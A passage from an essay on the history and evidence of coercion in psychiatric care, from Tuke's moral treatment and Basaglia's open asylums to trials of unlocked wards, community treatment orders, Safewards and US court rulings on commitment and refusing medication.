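The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the best-known criticism of moral treatment in his 1961 history of madness. He argued that reformers like Tuke had replaced physical restraint with self-restraint rather than freeing the mad. A chained patient could rage at the chain, but patients at the Retreat knew that others were watching and judging their behaviour, and they learned to watch and judge themselves and to feel guilty when they lapsed. Foucault's example was the Retreat's tea parties, where staff treated patients as guests and expected good manners in return, so patients could take part only by hiding their madness.

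Tuke gives this reading some support. He thought patients controlled themselves partly because they knew their treatment and release depended on how they behaved. He wrote that the wish for esteem led many "to struggle to conceal and overcome their morbid propensities". Staff who reward calm behaviour will find it hard to tell whether a patient has overcome a symptom or only concealed it. But many people who are frightened by their own impulses want help in controlling them. Tuke's patients may have experienced being expected to control themselves as respect, at least compared with the treatment at Bethlem.

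Historians have accepted parts of Foucault's argument. Andrew Scull agreed that moral treatment trained people to discipline themselves, which he connected with the demands of a market economy. Roy Porter thought that Foucault exaggerated the break with the past, because some English madhouse keepers had used psychological methods well before Tuke. Suzuki's account of Hanwell also only partly fits Foucault's argument, because the detailed timetables, fines and surprise inspections applied mainly to the attendants, and Conolly had little confidence that he could influence a patient's mind.

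### Whether restraint was only renamed

Critics at the time accused non-restraint asylums of still using force but calling it something else. Their main example was seclusion, which meant locking a patient alone in a room. Hadwen and William Cookson, a physician at Lincoln, wrote to *The Lancet* about a violent patient known as Miss A. Staff could no longer strap her down, so they kept her in her room day and night, where she threw her food and beat her head against the door until it was stained with blood. She also threw her chamber pot, so the asylum decided to bolt it to the floor. Cookson thought such treatment was far more dangerous than mechanical restraint because it was harder to detect.

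Hill replied that Hadwen had used seclusion freely himself. But in 1841 the next house surgeon, William Smith, stopped secluding Miss A. He pointed out that the asylum's records showed violent clashes every week while she was locked up, so seclusion had not kept anyone safe. He also accepted that an occasional blow was less harmful than permanent confinement. According to Smith, Miss A had a few more outbreaks and then became good-natured, went into town with her attendant and joined the other patients at dances. Smith wanted his experiment to succeed, but even a much smaller improvement would count against Hadwen's claim that nobody could manage her humanely without instruments. Lincoln gave up seclusion soon afterwards.

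Conolly kept seclusion because he thought a quiet room protected an agitated patient from the noise of the ward. For the most violent patients, he installed rooms with walls and floors padded with coconut fibre. When the Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy, the official inspectors, visited Hanwell in 1843, they saw four or five nurses force a struggling woman into a cell, where she threw herself against the door. In their 1844 report, they called manual force and seclusion "only particular modes of restraint". They worried that seclusion was easier to hide than a strait-waistcoat, and proposed that asylums record it too. An Act of 1845 required registers of both restraint and seclusion.

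Lincoln had also begun to record each time attendants held a patient for more than ten minutes. The Lincoln Lunatic Asylum's 1843 report lists only three cases in two years. Attendants dismissed for mistreating patients told the board that staff had held people for days at a time, but the board did not believe them. The attendants had a motive to lie, though the board also had a reputation to protect, and the register left out holds of ten minutes or less. Under rules in the same report, staff could not subdue violent patients with opiates or with antimony, a drug that causes nausea, but doctors could still prescribe both for other medical reasons.

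Other asylums did use drugs in this way. *On Non-Mechanical Restraint in the Treatment of the Insane*, an 1854 article sceptical of total abolition, reviewed superintendents' replies to a circular from the Commissioners. The physician at Bethlem reported no mechanical restraint, but gave sedatives, and sometimes antimony, to patients whom seclusion did not calm. Two doctors at Denbigh used cold baths for extreme violence. The article argued, fairly, that nobody should take a claim of non-restraint seriously without knowing how much the asylum used such measures. The surgeon at Lincoln wrote that his asylum had used no mechanical restraint since 17 April 1840, which suggests that it had used some after March 1837, Hill's date for abolition there. He had also seen attendants hold patients down, and thought it "a most cruel kind of restraint".

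Most of the profession remained unconvinced. The article lists about 70 respondents who favoured limited use of restraint, about 30 who wanted total abolition, and another 13 who did not use restraint but gave no general opinion. It lists Conolly himself among those who allowed restraint in surgical cases. *Dr. Charlesworth and Mr. Gardiner Hill*, another article of 1854, reports that he told a court that doctors could not always do without it.

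Most American superintendents went on using restraint as well. The historian Nancy Tomes, whose work Suzuki discusses, attributes the difference between the two countries in the 1870s largely to professional rivalry. Doctors at British public asylums used non-restraint to raise their standing against private madhouse owners and lay reformers, whereas American doctors had less need to. If she is right, the spread of non-restraint in Britain and its rejection in America are both weak evidence about whether it worked.

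Lincoln's records show that an asylum could cut restraint from more than 27,000 hours a year to almost none while holding more patients. They cannot show that counting caused the fall, because nobody compared Lincoln with a similar asylum that kept no register. The counts let Smith test whether seclusion prevented violence, and let critics ask what had replaced the straps. But each register covered only the kinds of force the asylum had decided to count. Staff made the entries, and former patients such as John Perceval had to publish their own accounts.

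## Open wards in Trieste and trials of less coercive care

The English reformers of the 1830s stopped strapping patients down but still kept them in asylums. Franco Basaglia, an Italian psychiatrist, came to think that the asylum was the bigger problem. In 1961 he became director of the provincial asylum at Gorizia, on the Yugoslav border, which held about 500 patients. He took this dead-end job because the University of Padua had told him he would never advance there. The historian John Foot writes that Basaglia saw no medical benefit in how asylums treated people, and became convinced that they caused or worsened some of their patients' disturbing behaviour (*Franco Basaglia and the radical psychiatry movement in Italy, 1961–78*, 2014).

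This causal claim is hard to test. Most controlled studies of less coercive care address the more cautious question of whether a hospital can loosen its control without more people getting hurt.

### The illness in brackets

Basaglia took much of his picture of the asylum from Goffman. His wife and collaborator, Franca Ongaro, translated Goffman's *Asylums* into Italian. He also drew on phenomenology, a school of philosophy whose practitioners put a belief "in brackets", setting it aside for a while without denying it. Basaglia wanted psychiatrists to do this with the diagnosis because he thought the diagnosis prevented a proper relationship with the patient.

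Bracketing can also help a doctor see what the institution is doing. A doctor who knows that a man has schizophrenia can attribute his silence, his rages and his attempts to leave to the illness without ever examining the ward. If some of this behaviour stops after the doctor sets the diagnosis aside and changes the ward, the ward was probably contributing to it. Whatever persists may come from the illness. The doctor eventually has to consider the diagnosis again, or he will blame the ward for all of the man's behaviour.

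At Gorizia, Basaglia's team stopped using restraint, cut back electroshock treatment, unlocked wards and tore down walls and fences. From 1965 they held hospital-wide meetings for patients. They published transcripts of these meetings, along with interviews with patients, in books such as *L'istituzione negata* ("The Institution Denied"), a bestseller in Italy in 1968. Italians could read the patients' own words, whereas staff at St Elizabeths usually paraphrased patients' objections in case files. In January 1969, more than ten million people saw some of the Gorizia patients on television.

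In September 1968 a patient on day release murdered his wife in Gorizia. In 1972, after Basaglia had moved to Trieste, a former patient there murdered his parents. Both times Basaglia and his colleagues took full responsibility but argued that the real problem was the system. Two such crimes are weak evidence on whether open asylums are more dangerous than closed ones, whose patients may also kill someone after discharge. But the team's answer has the same weakness as Goffman's account of the patients' councils, because no outcome can count against opening the doors if the system is blamed for both disturbed behaviour inside an asylum and murder outside it.

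### Closing San Giovanni

When Basaglia took over San Giovanni, the asylum in Trieste, in 1971, it had 1,182 patients, 90% of them there involuntarily. This time the plan was to close the hospital. His team unlocked the wards, ended the separation of men and women, and set up cooperatives in which patients could work. Former patients received money and housing. The asylum closed for good in August 1980.

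By Foot's figures, the number of patients fell to 625 in 1974 and 132 in 1977. These figures exclude people with the status of "guest", of whom San Giovanni still had 433 at the beginning of 1977. Including guests, 565 people remained, so the hospital's population had roughly halved while its official number of patients had fallen by almost 90%. The change of status mattered, since only 51 of the 565 were still there by compulsion. But it also helps to explain why two British critics, Jones and Poletti, argued in 1986 that the hospital had not really closed. Their article was otherwise positive about Trieste.

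Basaglia removed control and also took on 122 people to work in the asylum. By the end, the workers outnumbered the patients. As at Lincoln in the 1830s, so much changed at once that nobody can separate the effect of freedom from the effects of company, work and somewhere to live.

Trieste also replaced Gorizia's general assemblies with daily open staff meetings for deciding strategy, though everyone could attend the meetings on each ward. The doctors were closing the hospital from above, and Foot notes that, as a result, no real patients' movement emerged in Italy. Patients gained far more freedom than the councils at St Elizabeths had ever won, but seem to have had less formal say in how it happened.

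### Law 180

In May 1978 Italy passed Law 180, often called the Basaglia Law. Badano (2024), in *The Basaglia Law. Returning dignity to psychiatric patients*, objects that the name gives one man credit for the work of countless people. According to *Mental healthcare in South Tyrol*, the law banned new admissions to the state asylums and moved hospital treatment to small units in general hospitals, each with no more than 15 acute beds. Each psychiatric service had to provide all the care, much of it outside hospital, for an area of 50,000 to 200,000 people. The law still allowed compulsory treatment, but under detailed conditions meant to protect patients' rights.

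Only some regions built exemplary community services, and closing all the asylums took at least twenty years. Much of the burden fell on families, who had to cope with seriously troubled relatives after years of confinement. Critics accused the reformers of abandoning patients, and the psychiatrists Roth and Kroll called the law a disaster in a 1986 book. Foot thinks many such verdicts rested on flimsy evidence, including an earlier article by Jones and Poletti based on a short study tour and some press quotations. He accepts, though, that former patients could easily be left without care.

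According to *The quantification of the psychiatric revolution*, Basaglia argued in 1964 that abolishing asylums would improve their patients' mental health. The falling patient numbers cannot show whether it did, because they record only where people were.

Trieste still had no psychiatric hospital when Foot wrote in 2014. San Giovanni had become a park with a school, health services, cooperatives, bars and part of the university. The Council of Europe's *Open Door Policy*, a review of practice in several countries, cites a 2014 description of the city's mental health care as an open-door system without restraint.

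### Locked and open doors

Hospitals lock ward doors mainly because they fear that patients will leave and harm themselves or someone else. *Suicide amongst psychiatric in-patients who abscond from the ward* cites a British study of inpatients who died by suicide away from the hospital, in which 63% had left without permission. Other studies found 36% to 40%. A locked door might have saved some of these people, but it does not protect patients on permitted leave, who account for 50% to 85% of all inpatient suicides according to estimates cited in *Open Doors by Fair Means* (Schreiber, Metzger and colleagues, 2022). These figures are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how many suicides locked doors could prevent, even in principle.

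*Prevalence and Risk Factors for Absconding* lists patients' reasons for leaving, including fear of the ward or of other patients, boredom, loneliness and worry about problems at home. Locking the door keeps these patients in without addressing any of those reasons.

The largest study of locked doors, *Suicide risk and absconding in psychiatric hospitals* (Huber, Schneeberger and colleagues, 2016), covers 349,574 admissions to 21 German hospitals between 1998 and 2012. The researchers matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, which left 145,738 cases, and made two comparisons. The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely where doors were open.

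| Outcome | Hospitals without locked wards, compared with hospitals that had them | Open wards, compared with locked wards |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1.33 (0.80–2.11) | 0.82 (0.38–1.77) |
| Attempted suicide | 1.06 (0.79–1.41) | 0.66 (0.50–0.86) |
| Absconding, then returning | 1.29 (0.87–1.93) | 0.63 (0.52–0.76) |
| Absconding without returning | 1.09 (0.72–1.66) | 0.71 (0.55–0.93) |

In the comparison of wards, patients on open wards attempted suicide and absconded less often, perhaps because a hospital with both kinds of ward tends to put the patients it is most worried about on the locked one. Matching can correct for this only as far as the records show what worried the staff. The comparison of hospitals is fairer, because a hospital without locked wards has to put its riskiest patients on open ones, and it shows no advantage for open doors. All four ratios are slightly above 1, though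 chance could explain every one of them. The interval for suicide runs from a fifth lower to more than twice as high in hospitals without locked wards. Huber and colleagues reasonably conclude that locked doors might not be able to prevent suicide, but the data are also compatible with locked doors preventing quite a lot of it.

The hospitals also differed in other ways. According to a summary by The Center for Health Design (2017), only four of the 21 had no locked wards throughout the study period, and their patients were older and more often voluntary. These four hospitals probably also admitted people at lower risk. Two German psychiatrists, Pollmächer and Steinert, called the classification of hospitals as "open" arbitrary, which Huber and colleagues deny. Schreiber and colleagues, whose study Steinert also worked on, complain that "open-door policy" could mean anything from an attitude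 to doors that were open all day, every day.

A trial at Lovisenberg hospital in Oslo, published in 2024, assigned patients to wards at random so that the choice of ward would not depend on the patient. Indregard, Nussle and colleagues, in *Open-door policy versus treatment-as-usual in urban psychiatric inpatient wards*, drew lots to choose two of the hospital's five regular acute wards. These wards kept their doors open from nine in the morning to nine at night unless locking them was the only way to keep people safe. The other three stayed locked. An ethics committee waived the consent requirement, so the trial could include all 556 eligible patients. About three-quarters of them were in hospital involuntarily.

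Staff used at least one coercive measure in 26.5% of stays on the open wards and 33.4% on the locked ones. The researchers aimed to show that open wards were no more than 15 percentage points worse, and the result was well within that margin. The confidence interval runs from 0.7 points worse to 14.5 points better, so they did not show that open wards were better. Patients on the open wards also had shorter stays, with a median of 16 days against 21, which left less time for coercion to occur. In the first week, the rates of coercion were close, at 17.1% on the open wards and 18.6% on the locked ones.

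The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its conclusion that open doors "could be safely implemented" suggests. Staff reported 0.15 violent incidents per stay on the open wards and 0.18 on the locked ones, a difference that chance could explain. Nobody died by suicide, but only 245 patients were on the open wards. If the true risk there had been one suicide per 100 stays, there would still have been about a one in twelve chance of no suicides. The researchers had planned to count absconding, but extra work during the pandemic stopped staff from recording it reliably, which is a serious gap in a trial of unlocked doors. They also excluded 94 people who were in criminal custody or had a history of persistent violence, and the doors were open for only 73% of the planned hours.

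Patients on the open wards felt safer and less coerced than those on the comparison wards, with average coercion scores of 1.3 and 1.8 respectively on a scale from 0 to 4. Only about 30% of patients answered these questions, and those with the worst experiences may have been the least likely to respond.

Randomisation seems to have made a difference to the result. *The association between the admission to wards with open- vs. closed-door policy* (Krückl, Moeller and colleagues, 2023), a non-randomised study of 22,172 stays in Basel, found that the odds of coercion were 67% to 91% lower on open-door wards. The same calculation for the randomised Oslo trial gives a reduction of about 28%. Basel may have better open wards, but it is more likely that its closed wards received the patients whom staff would have coerced on either kind of ward.

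Schreiber and colleagues studied how much of the day staff could keep ward doors open if they tried. At two German hospitals, in Friedrichshafen and Tübingen, they alternated admissions between a ward where staff tried to keep the doors open and a similar ward where they did not. The Friedrichshafen ward went from being open 34% of the day to 81%, but the Tübingen ward only went from 22% to 31%. Absconding, aggression and suicide attempts showed no clear pattern at either hospital.

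Staff recorded why they locked the doors, and nearly all their reasons concerned patients. A patient was too ill to communicate (26% of cases), suicidal (20%) or disoriented (13%). Staff shortages, absent doctors and doctors' uncertainty together made up 2.5%. Yet Schreiber and colleagues did not think differences between patients could explain the gap between the two wards. Staff in Friedrichshafen were more used to open doors, and the ward had hired an extra nurse for the study, which Tübingen could not do. When nobody is free to sit with a disoriented patient, staff may have a good reason to lock the door, but they will record only the disorientation as the reason.

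Schreiber and colleagues doubt that acute wards with many involuntary patients can keep their doors open all the time without using other forms of coercion, and they point out that some patients might find a nurse's constant presence more intrusive than a lock. Staff can still use force on an open ward. On a Spanish open-door unit described in *Prevalence and Predictors of Mechanical Restraint in Involuntary Patients*, they mechanically restrained 14.8% of involuntary patients.

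### Compulsion outside the hospital

While some hospitals were unlocking their doors, many governments extended compulsion to people living at home. In 2008 England and Wales introduced community treatment orders, similar to New Zealand's, that allow doctors to recall patients to hospital.

The OCTET trial, published in 2013, tested whether these orders keep people well. According to *Community treatment orders* (Burns and Molodynski, 2014), the trial randomly assigned 333 patients with psychosis who were about to leave hospital to two groups. One group went onto an order. The law did not allow the researchers to send the other group straight to voluntary care, so these patients first had a short period of leave while still formally detained. The median time under compulsion was 183 days in the first group and eight in the second, and the two groups saw their clinical teams equally often.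 After a year, 36% of each group had gone back into hospital.

More than a fifth of the patients did not get what the trial assigned them, including 40 in the leave group whom doctors put on an order anyway. This would tend to hide any difference between the groups. When the researchers left such patients out, 35% of those on orders and 39% of those on leave returned to hospital. The difference was still not significant, though the patients on orders spent less time in hospital.

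Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, argued that the trial had studied the wrong patients and that the psychiatrists probably did not use the orders assertively. Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues (2016), in *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years*, followed 198 of the patients and found that doctors had recalled 40% of them to hospital, so the objection about assertiveness now looks weaker. The objection about patient selection is harder to answer, because nobody knows how many eligible patients the doctors never put forward for the trial.

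Some consultants stopped entering patients into the trial because they had "seen with their own eyes" that the orders worked. This dismayed Burns and Molodynski, since nobody can see how a patient would have done without the order. It is also easy to read either outcome as support for the order, taking a patient's staying well as proof that it works and a relapse as proof that it was needed.

OCTET is also evidence about Basaglia's claim, although that was not its purpose. If compulsion itself drove people back into hospital, the group with six months of it should have been readmitted more often than the group with eight days, but it was not. Readmission is a crude measure, though, because a patient who resents an order may keep quiet and take the tablets, like Jeff in New Zealand.

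Later findings mostly match OCTET's. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* cites a 2018 review of 41 studies that found no consistent evidence that compulsory community treatment reduces readmissions or shortens hospital stays. *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders* (Bull, Sara and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,506 people in New South Wales who left hospital on an order with 9,761 who went into voluntary care. The two groups had similar odds of readmission for any reason within a year, but the people on orders had higher odds of a psychiatric admission.

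Among people on orders, those with schizophrenia and similar psychoses had odds of readmission a third lower than those with other diagnoses. Bull and colleagues suggest that orders may therefore still help people with these psychoses. But psychosis went with nearly as much lower odds (28%) in the whole sample, which included people in voluntary care, so the orders may have had little to do with the difference. The records also lacked information on how ill people were or how much insight they had, so the researchers did not attempt a causal analysis.

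### What sets off conflict on a ward

The Safewards programme comes closest to testing whether institutions provoke the behaviour they then control. It focuses on flashpoints, which *Safewards Impact in Inpatient Mental Health Units in Victoria, Australia* describes as situations that come just before a conflict and may lead to it. How staff act can make a flashpoint more or less likely to turn into a conflict.

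*Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2015) tested the programme on 31 randomly chosen wards in and around London. Staff on 16 wards introduced ten changes, such as saying something good about each patient when handing over to the next shift, looking out for bad news that a patient might be about to receive, and talking to everyone after a frightening incident. Staff on the other 15 wards got pedometer competitions, healthy snacks and desk exercises. To make both groups expect an improvement, the researchers told these staff that being healthier would make them better nurses and so reduce conflict.

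At the end of each shift, the nurse in charge recorded conflict, such as verbal aggression, self-harm and attempts to abscond, and containment, such as restraint, seclusion and forced medication. On shifts with incidents, Safewards reduced the rate of conflict by 15% and the rate of containment by 23.2% compared with the other wards. In a *Corrigendum*, Bowers, James and colleagues (2016) corrected the containment figure from 26.4%. The proportion of shifts with no incidents did not change significantly.

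The trial is decent evidence that staff behaviour contributes to conflict, because the way nurses spoke to patients should not have mattered if illness alone caused these incidents. Still, a 15% reduction leaves most of the conflict unexplained. The trial is weaker evidence that control causes conflict. Safewards mainly changed how staff treated patients, and the use of force and conflict fell together, so either decline could have led to the other. A direct test of looping would have to follow individual refusals, which none of these trials did. It might randomly assign wards to respond to a refused tablet with either a conversation or a loss of privileges, and then count what the patient refused next.

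The trial also has large gaps in its data because nurses failed to return more than half of the shift reports in the final period. The missing shifts on the Safewards wards would have needed about two extra conflicts each to cancel out the result. That is a lot, but busy nurses are most likely to skip a form on a bad shift. When researchers visited, they found evidence of only 38% of the programme in use on average. The full programme might do more, or something else might have caused part of the improvement.

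Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* reports that Safewards reduced seclusion in a controlled study of 44 Australian units. *Exploring the Impact of Safewards on Aggression and Coercion* (Karlsson, Björkdahl and colleagues, 2026) followed nine Swedish wards for up to two years and found no significant fall in aggression, or in coercive measures compared with nine similar wards. But the Swedish wards chose which of the ten Safewards changes to make, and none adopted more than five.

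Nurses in the London trial delivered the programme and also recorded its results. A nurse who has practised saying something good about a patient may stop recording his raised voice as verbal aggression. That could be an improvement in itself, but it would not mean the patient had changed. Bowers and colleagues considered putting observers on the wards but decided against it because one observer would miss too much and the cost would at least double. They also collected no data from patients.

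## Patients' campaigns and the legal right to refuse treatment

Safewards was meant to get nurses to treat patients better, and Basaglia asked psychiatrists to set the diagnosis aside for a while, but both left the decisions with staff. A patient who objected to a drug or a locked door still had to convince the staff who had imposed it. From the 1840s onwards, some former patients campaigned for juries, inspectors or judges to decide instead, since an outsider might listen to a patient whom staff had stopped believing.

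### Perceval, Packard and Chamberlin

John Perceval, a son of the British prime minister Spencer Perceval, spent about three years in private asylums in the early 1830s. He admitted that he had been mad, and the full title of his two-volume account, *A Narrative of the Treatment Experienced by a Gentleman* (1838 and 1840), mentions his "mental derangement". He could therefore accuse his keepers of mistreating him without claiming that he had been sane.

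In 1845 Perceval helped found the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society, which tried to find and free people held unjustly in asylums. Two doctors' certificates were enough to confine a private patient. A committee pointed out, in a report printed in *Medical Intelligence and News*, that everyone involved in such a confinement, apart from the official Lunacy Commissioners, might have a stake in it.

Medical journals were sceptical of the Society. One review, *An Appeal from Bethlehem* (1851), called Perceval kind and benevolent but doubted that anyone needed his organisation. When he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee, *The Parliamentary Inquiry and Popular Notions Concerning the Treatment of Lunatics* mocked him as the self-appointed "attorney-general of her Majesty's madmen". The committee also asked the Society's solicitor, Bolden, for an example of a certificate deliberately miscopied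 to justify a confinement. He had none, and explained that outsiders only ever saw the copies. *Proposed Legislation in Lunacy* used his answer to argue that the critics were relying on suspicion, although he had also explained why he could not get proof.

Elizabeth Packard, unlike Perceval, denied that she had ever been insane. In 1860 her husband, a Calvinist minister in Illinois, committed her to the state asylum after she disputed his religious teaching. Illinois law let a husband do this without the evidence of insanity that it required in other cases. She spent three years there before a jury considered her sanity in 1864. A doctor who testified for her husband said he thought her insane partly because she disliked being called insane. The jury took seven minutes to find her sane. She then lobbied legislators, and in 1867 Illinois began to require a jury trial before anyone could be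 committed.

Judi Chamberlin, an American confined to a psychiatric hospital in the 1960s, belonged to an ex-patients' movement that began around 1970. She told the National Empowerment Center that when she wrote *On Our Own* (1978), her book about patient-run services, nothing in print described patients organising for their rights. Many of the movement's groups excluded mental health professionals, because groups that admitted them soon lost control of their aims. These groups also treated members' anger at psychiatry as legitimate rather than as a symptom. Professionals who invited ex-patients to meetings sometimes complained that the ex-patients were "disruptive".

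In *Citizenship Rights and Psychiatric Disability*, adapted from a 1996 talk, Chamberlin objected even to the phrase "the rights of the mentally ill" because it suggests that these people have different rights from everyone else. Many relatives disagreed with her. In New Politics' *Still fighting*, she described parents who said they loved their children and would trick them into getting help if they had to. These parents had often seen what happened when nobody stepped in, which a patients' group would hear less about.

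### Limits on confinement

A hearing before commitment, like the one Packard won for others, does little for a patient who has already been committed. Kenneth Donaldson had hearings before a Florida judge in 1957, when his father thought he had delusions. The judge found paranoid schizophrenia in Donaldson, who spent nearly 15 years in the state hospital and demanded his release throughout.

Donaldson had earned his own living for about 14 years before that, and nobody produced evidence that he had ever been dangerous. In 1963, a halfway house offered to take him. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, replied that he would release Donaldson only to his parents, who were too old and infirm to look after him. A college friend offered four times, and O'Connor refused each time. Staff called Donaldson's treatment "milieu therapy" and admitted in court that in his case this meant keeping him in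 the hospital.

In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state cannot confine a harmless person for mental illness alone if that person can live safely in freedom, either independently or with help from willing family or friends. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Donaldson was ill. The hospital had to argue about whether he was dangerous and could look after himself, and an employer or an old friend might know more about that than a psychiatrist. The Court left open whether a state may confine a harmless person in order to treat them.

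Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the ruling but thought that Donaldson's resistance should count in O'Connor's favour. He wrote that Donaldson had consistently refused treatment and denied being ill. In his view, admitting illness was the first step in effective therapy, and a lower court should consider this history when deciding whether O'Connor had acted in good faith. Donaldson, a Christian Scientist, did sometimes refuse medication. But he had also asked for occupational training and for a chance to discuss his case with staff, and the hospital repeatedly refused these requests.

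### The burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a commitment hearing it falls on the state, so patients do not have to prove they are sane. The standard of proof determines how sure the court must be. In most civil cases a claim only has to be more likely than not, which divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which puts nearly all of the risk on the state.

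In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard in between, "clear and convincing" evidence, because a wrongful confinement could hurt the individual much more than a wrongful release would hurt the state. The Court did not put a number on this, but some simple arithmetic shows the reasoning. Let p be the probability that someone meets the criteria for commitment, c the harm of confining them wrongly and r the harm of releasing them wrongly. Confining them has an expected harm of (1 − p) × c, and releasing them has an expected harm of p × r. Confinement is therefore the better choice only if

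p > c / (c + r).

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If wrongful confinement is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. A refusal that raises the probability of a disorder from 30% to 34% would leave it well below both thresholds.

Frank Addington conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists said he needed a closed ward because he had refused outpatient treatment and escaped from hospitals. His resistance therefore counted against him, as did threats and assaults that he did not deny.

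The Court rejected the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that states might never be able to meet it. It also expected professional review and the concern of family and friends to correct wrongful commitments. Donaldson's case, four years earlier, should have made it less confident of that. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have adopted the criminal standard. Massachusetts had already done so in 1978, according to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*. Its state hospitals still had committed patients years later, so the state was evidently able to meet the standard.

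### Refusing medication

In 1975 seven patients sued Boston State Hospital for secluding and medicating people against their will. According to a report from the time of the trial, reprinted by Synapse (2024), the suit was the first American class action on mental patients' right to refuse treatment. Rubie Rogers, the first named plaintiff, had a history of hallucinations and occasional violence, so the case did not depend on the plaintiffs being well.

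In *Rogers v. Okin* (1979), the hospital argued that anyone it admitted was incompetent to make decisions about treatment, which would have meant that no refusal counted. But the state's lawyers conceded that a committed patient could sell his house. The federal judge, Joseph Tauro, found that most committed patients could understand the benefits, risks and discomfort of the drugs, especially if they had taken them before. They had "a right to be wrong" as long as nobody was in physical danger. Tauro allowed forced medication only in an emergency, when physical harm was substantially likely. The hospital had wanted to count "bizarre behavior" and extreme anxiety as emergencies too. Tauro awarded no damages, because the doctors had followed accepted practice.

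*The Right to Refuse Psychiatric Medication* quotes a patients' lawyer who called the ruling a "tremendous victory" and the president of the American Psychiatric Association, who called it "impossible" and "ill-considered". In *The Boston State Hospital case* (1980), the psychiatrists Appelbaum and Gutheil thought Tauro had misunderstood the drugs, and wrote of a "right to rot". When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the state's lawyer argued that leaving one patient in a deteriorated state would affect the other patients' health. This was a serious objection, because people on a ward cannot easily get away from each other, and Tauro's exception covered only physical harm.

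The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question. In 1983, in *Rogers v. Commissioner of the Department of Mental Health*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that committed patients keep the right to decide about treatment until a judge finds them incompetent. Even then, the judge must ask what the patient would have chosen if competent, which may not be what is medically best. Doctors could medicate without waiting for a judge to prevent "immediate, substantial, and irreversible deterioration", which partly met the psychiatrists' objection. But the court refused to let doctors make the decision in ordinary cases, because they also had to keep order in the hospital, and this could conflict with the interests of a patient who refused medication.

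### Capacity, advocates, time limits and advance directives

The Massachusetts court also held that a person may be competent to make some decisions but not others. In *Guardianship of Roe* (1992), for example, a judge found a man incompetent only to make decisions about antipsychotic drugs, and the finding had to concern his capacity at the time, not his history. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 also ties capacity to a particular decision. The person must be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice, and an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. A finding about one decision is easier to challenge than a general statement that a patient lacks insight. But English law still lets doctors treat many detained patients who have capacity and refuse treatment.

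Independent advocates help patients make such challenges. A patient at a Rogers hearing has a lawyer, and the court also appoints its own investigator. English law gives detained patients access to advocates who do not work for the hospital. An advocate can check a complaint and put it in terms that a court can act on, which a heavily medicated patient may struggle to do.

A time limit on an order makes the hospital prove its case again. Without one, the patient has to find a way to reopen the order, and Florida law gave Donaldson no court procedure for seeking release on the ground that he was harmless. The Massachusetts Probate and Family Court's *Guide to Rogers Guardianship* requires orders for forced medication to be reviewed at least once a year.

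In an advance directive, people state while well which treatments they would want or refuse if they became ill. A directive from John, the medical student in McDonald's example, could have shown his doctors which of his wishes to follow when he was manic. In Massachusetts, judges give "great weight" to a preference the patient expressed while competent. Courts may still have to decide whether the patient was competent when writing the directive, and whether it covers a drug that did not exist then.

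### What happened when patients refused

Hoge led an early study of the Massachusetts system and later a larger one, published in 1990, that followed more than 1,400 patients admitted to acute wards in the state. About 7% refused antipsychotic drugs for more than a day. They were sicker than the patients who accepted the drugs, stayed longer and disrupted the ward more, whether or not they had come in voluntarily. Some of those who refused eventually took the drugs voluntarily, some received them involuntarily, and others went without.

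The early study, by Hoge, Gutheil and Kaplan (1987), in *The Right to Refuse Treatment under Rogers v. Commissioner*, shows how rarely judges took the patient's side. Between January 1984 and May 1985, state hospitals filed 293 petitions to override refusals. Judges denied at most 12, or about 4%. Gutheil was hardly neutral, as a co-author of the "right to rot" article, but the numbers came from the lawyers who filed the petitions. The study compares the courts with other kinds of review:

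| Who reviewed refusals | Share of patients reviewed | Refusals upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts courts | About 2% | About 4% |
| Independent psychiatrists (two studies) | 10–13% | 3% and 5% |
| Medical director of Lima Hospital, after an adversarial hearing | 10.5% | 14% |
| Panel at Anoka State Hospital, Minnesota | 20% | 33%, excluding emergencies |

The Anoka panel included doctors, a nurse, a social worker, a pharmacist and a patient advocate. It cost about $30,000 a year, compared with more than $1 million for the Massachusetts hearings.

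### Mistaken refusals or ceremonial reviews

Judges may have overridden nearly every refusal because nearly all were mistaken. Brakel and Davis (2008) defend this view in *Overriding Mental Health Treatment Refusals*, arguing that patients often lack the capacity to use the right to refuse wisely, that courts exaggerate the drugs' side effects, and that the procedures keep people from treatment they need. Hoge's finding that refusers were sicker supports their view, as does the Schwartz study, in which most of the forcibly medicated patients later agreed with the decision.

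Appelbaum and a colleague similarly concluded that refusal came more from the dynamics of patients' illnesses than from a principled use of their rights. They studied 72 episodes of refusal over three months at a community mental health centre. Five seriously impaired the patient's care, and all five seemed to stem from delusions. But the other 67 did not seriously impair care, so a reviewer would have had little reason to override them.

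*Prospective study of patients' refusal of antipsychotic medication*, a 1997 study of 348 patients in Virginia, found that refusers scored higher on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, a standard measure of symptoms. That scale includes items for hostility and uncooperativeness, so refusing can itself raise a patient's score. This weakens the study as evidence that refusers are sicker. The insight scales that give points for compliance have the same problem.

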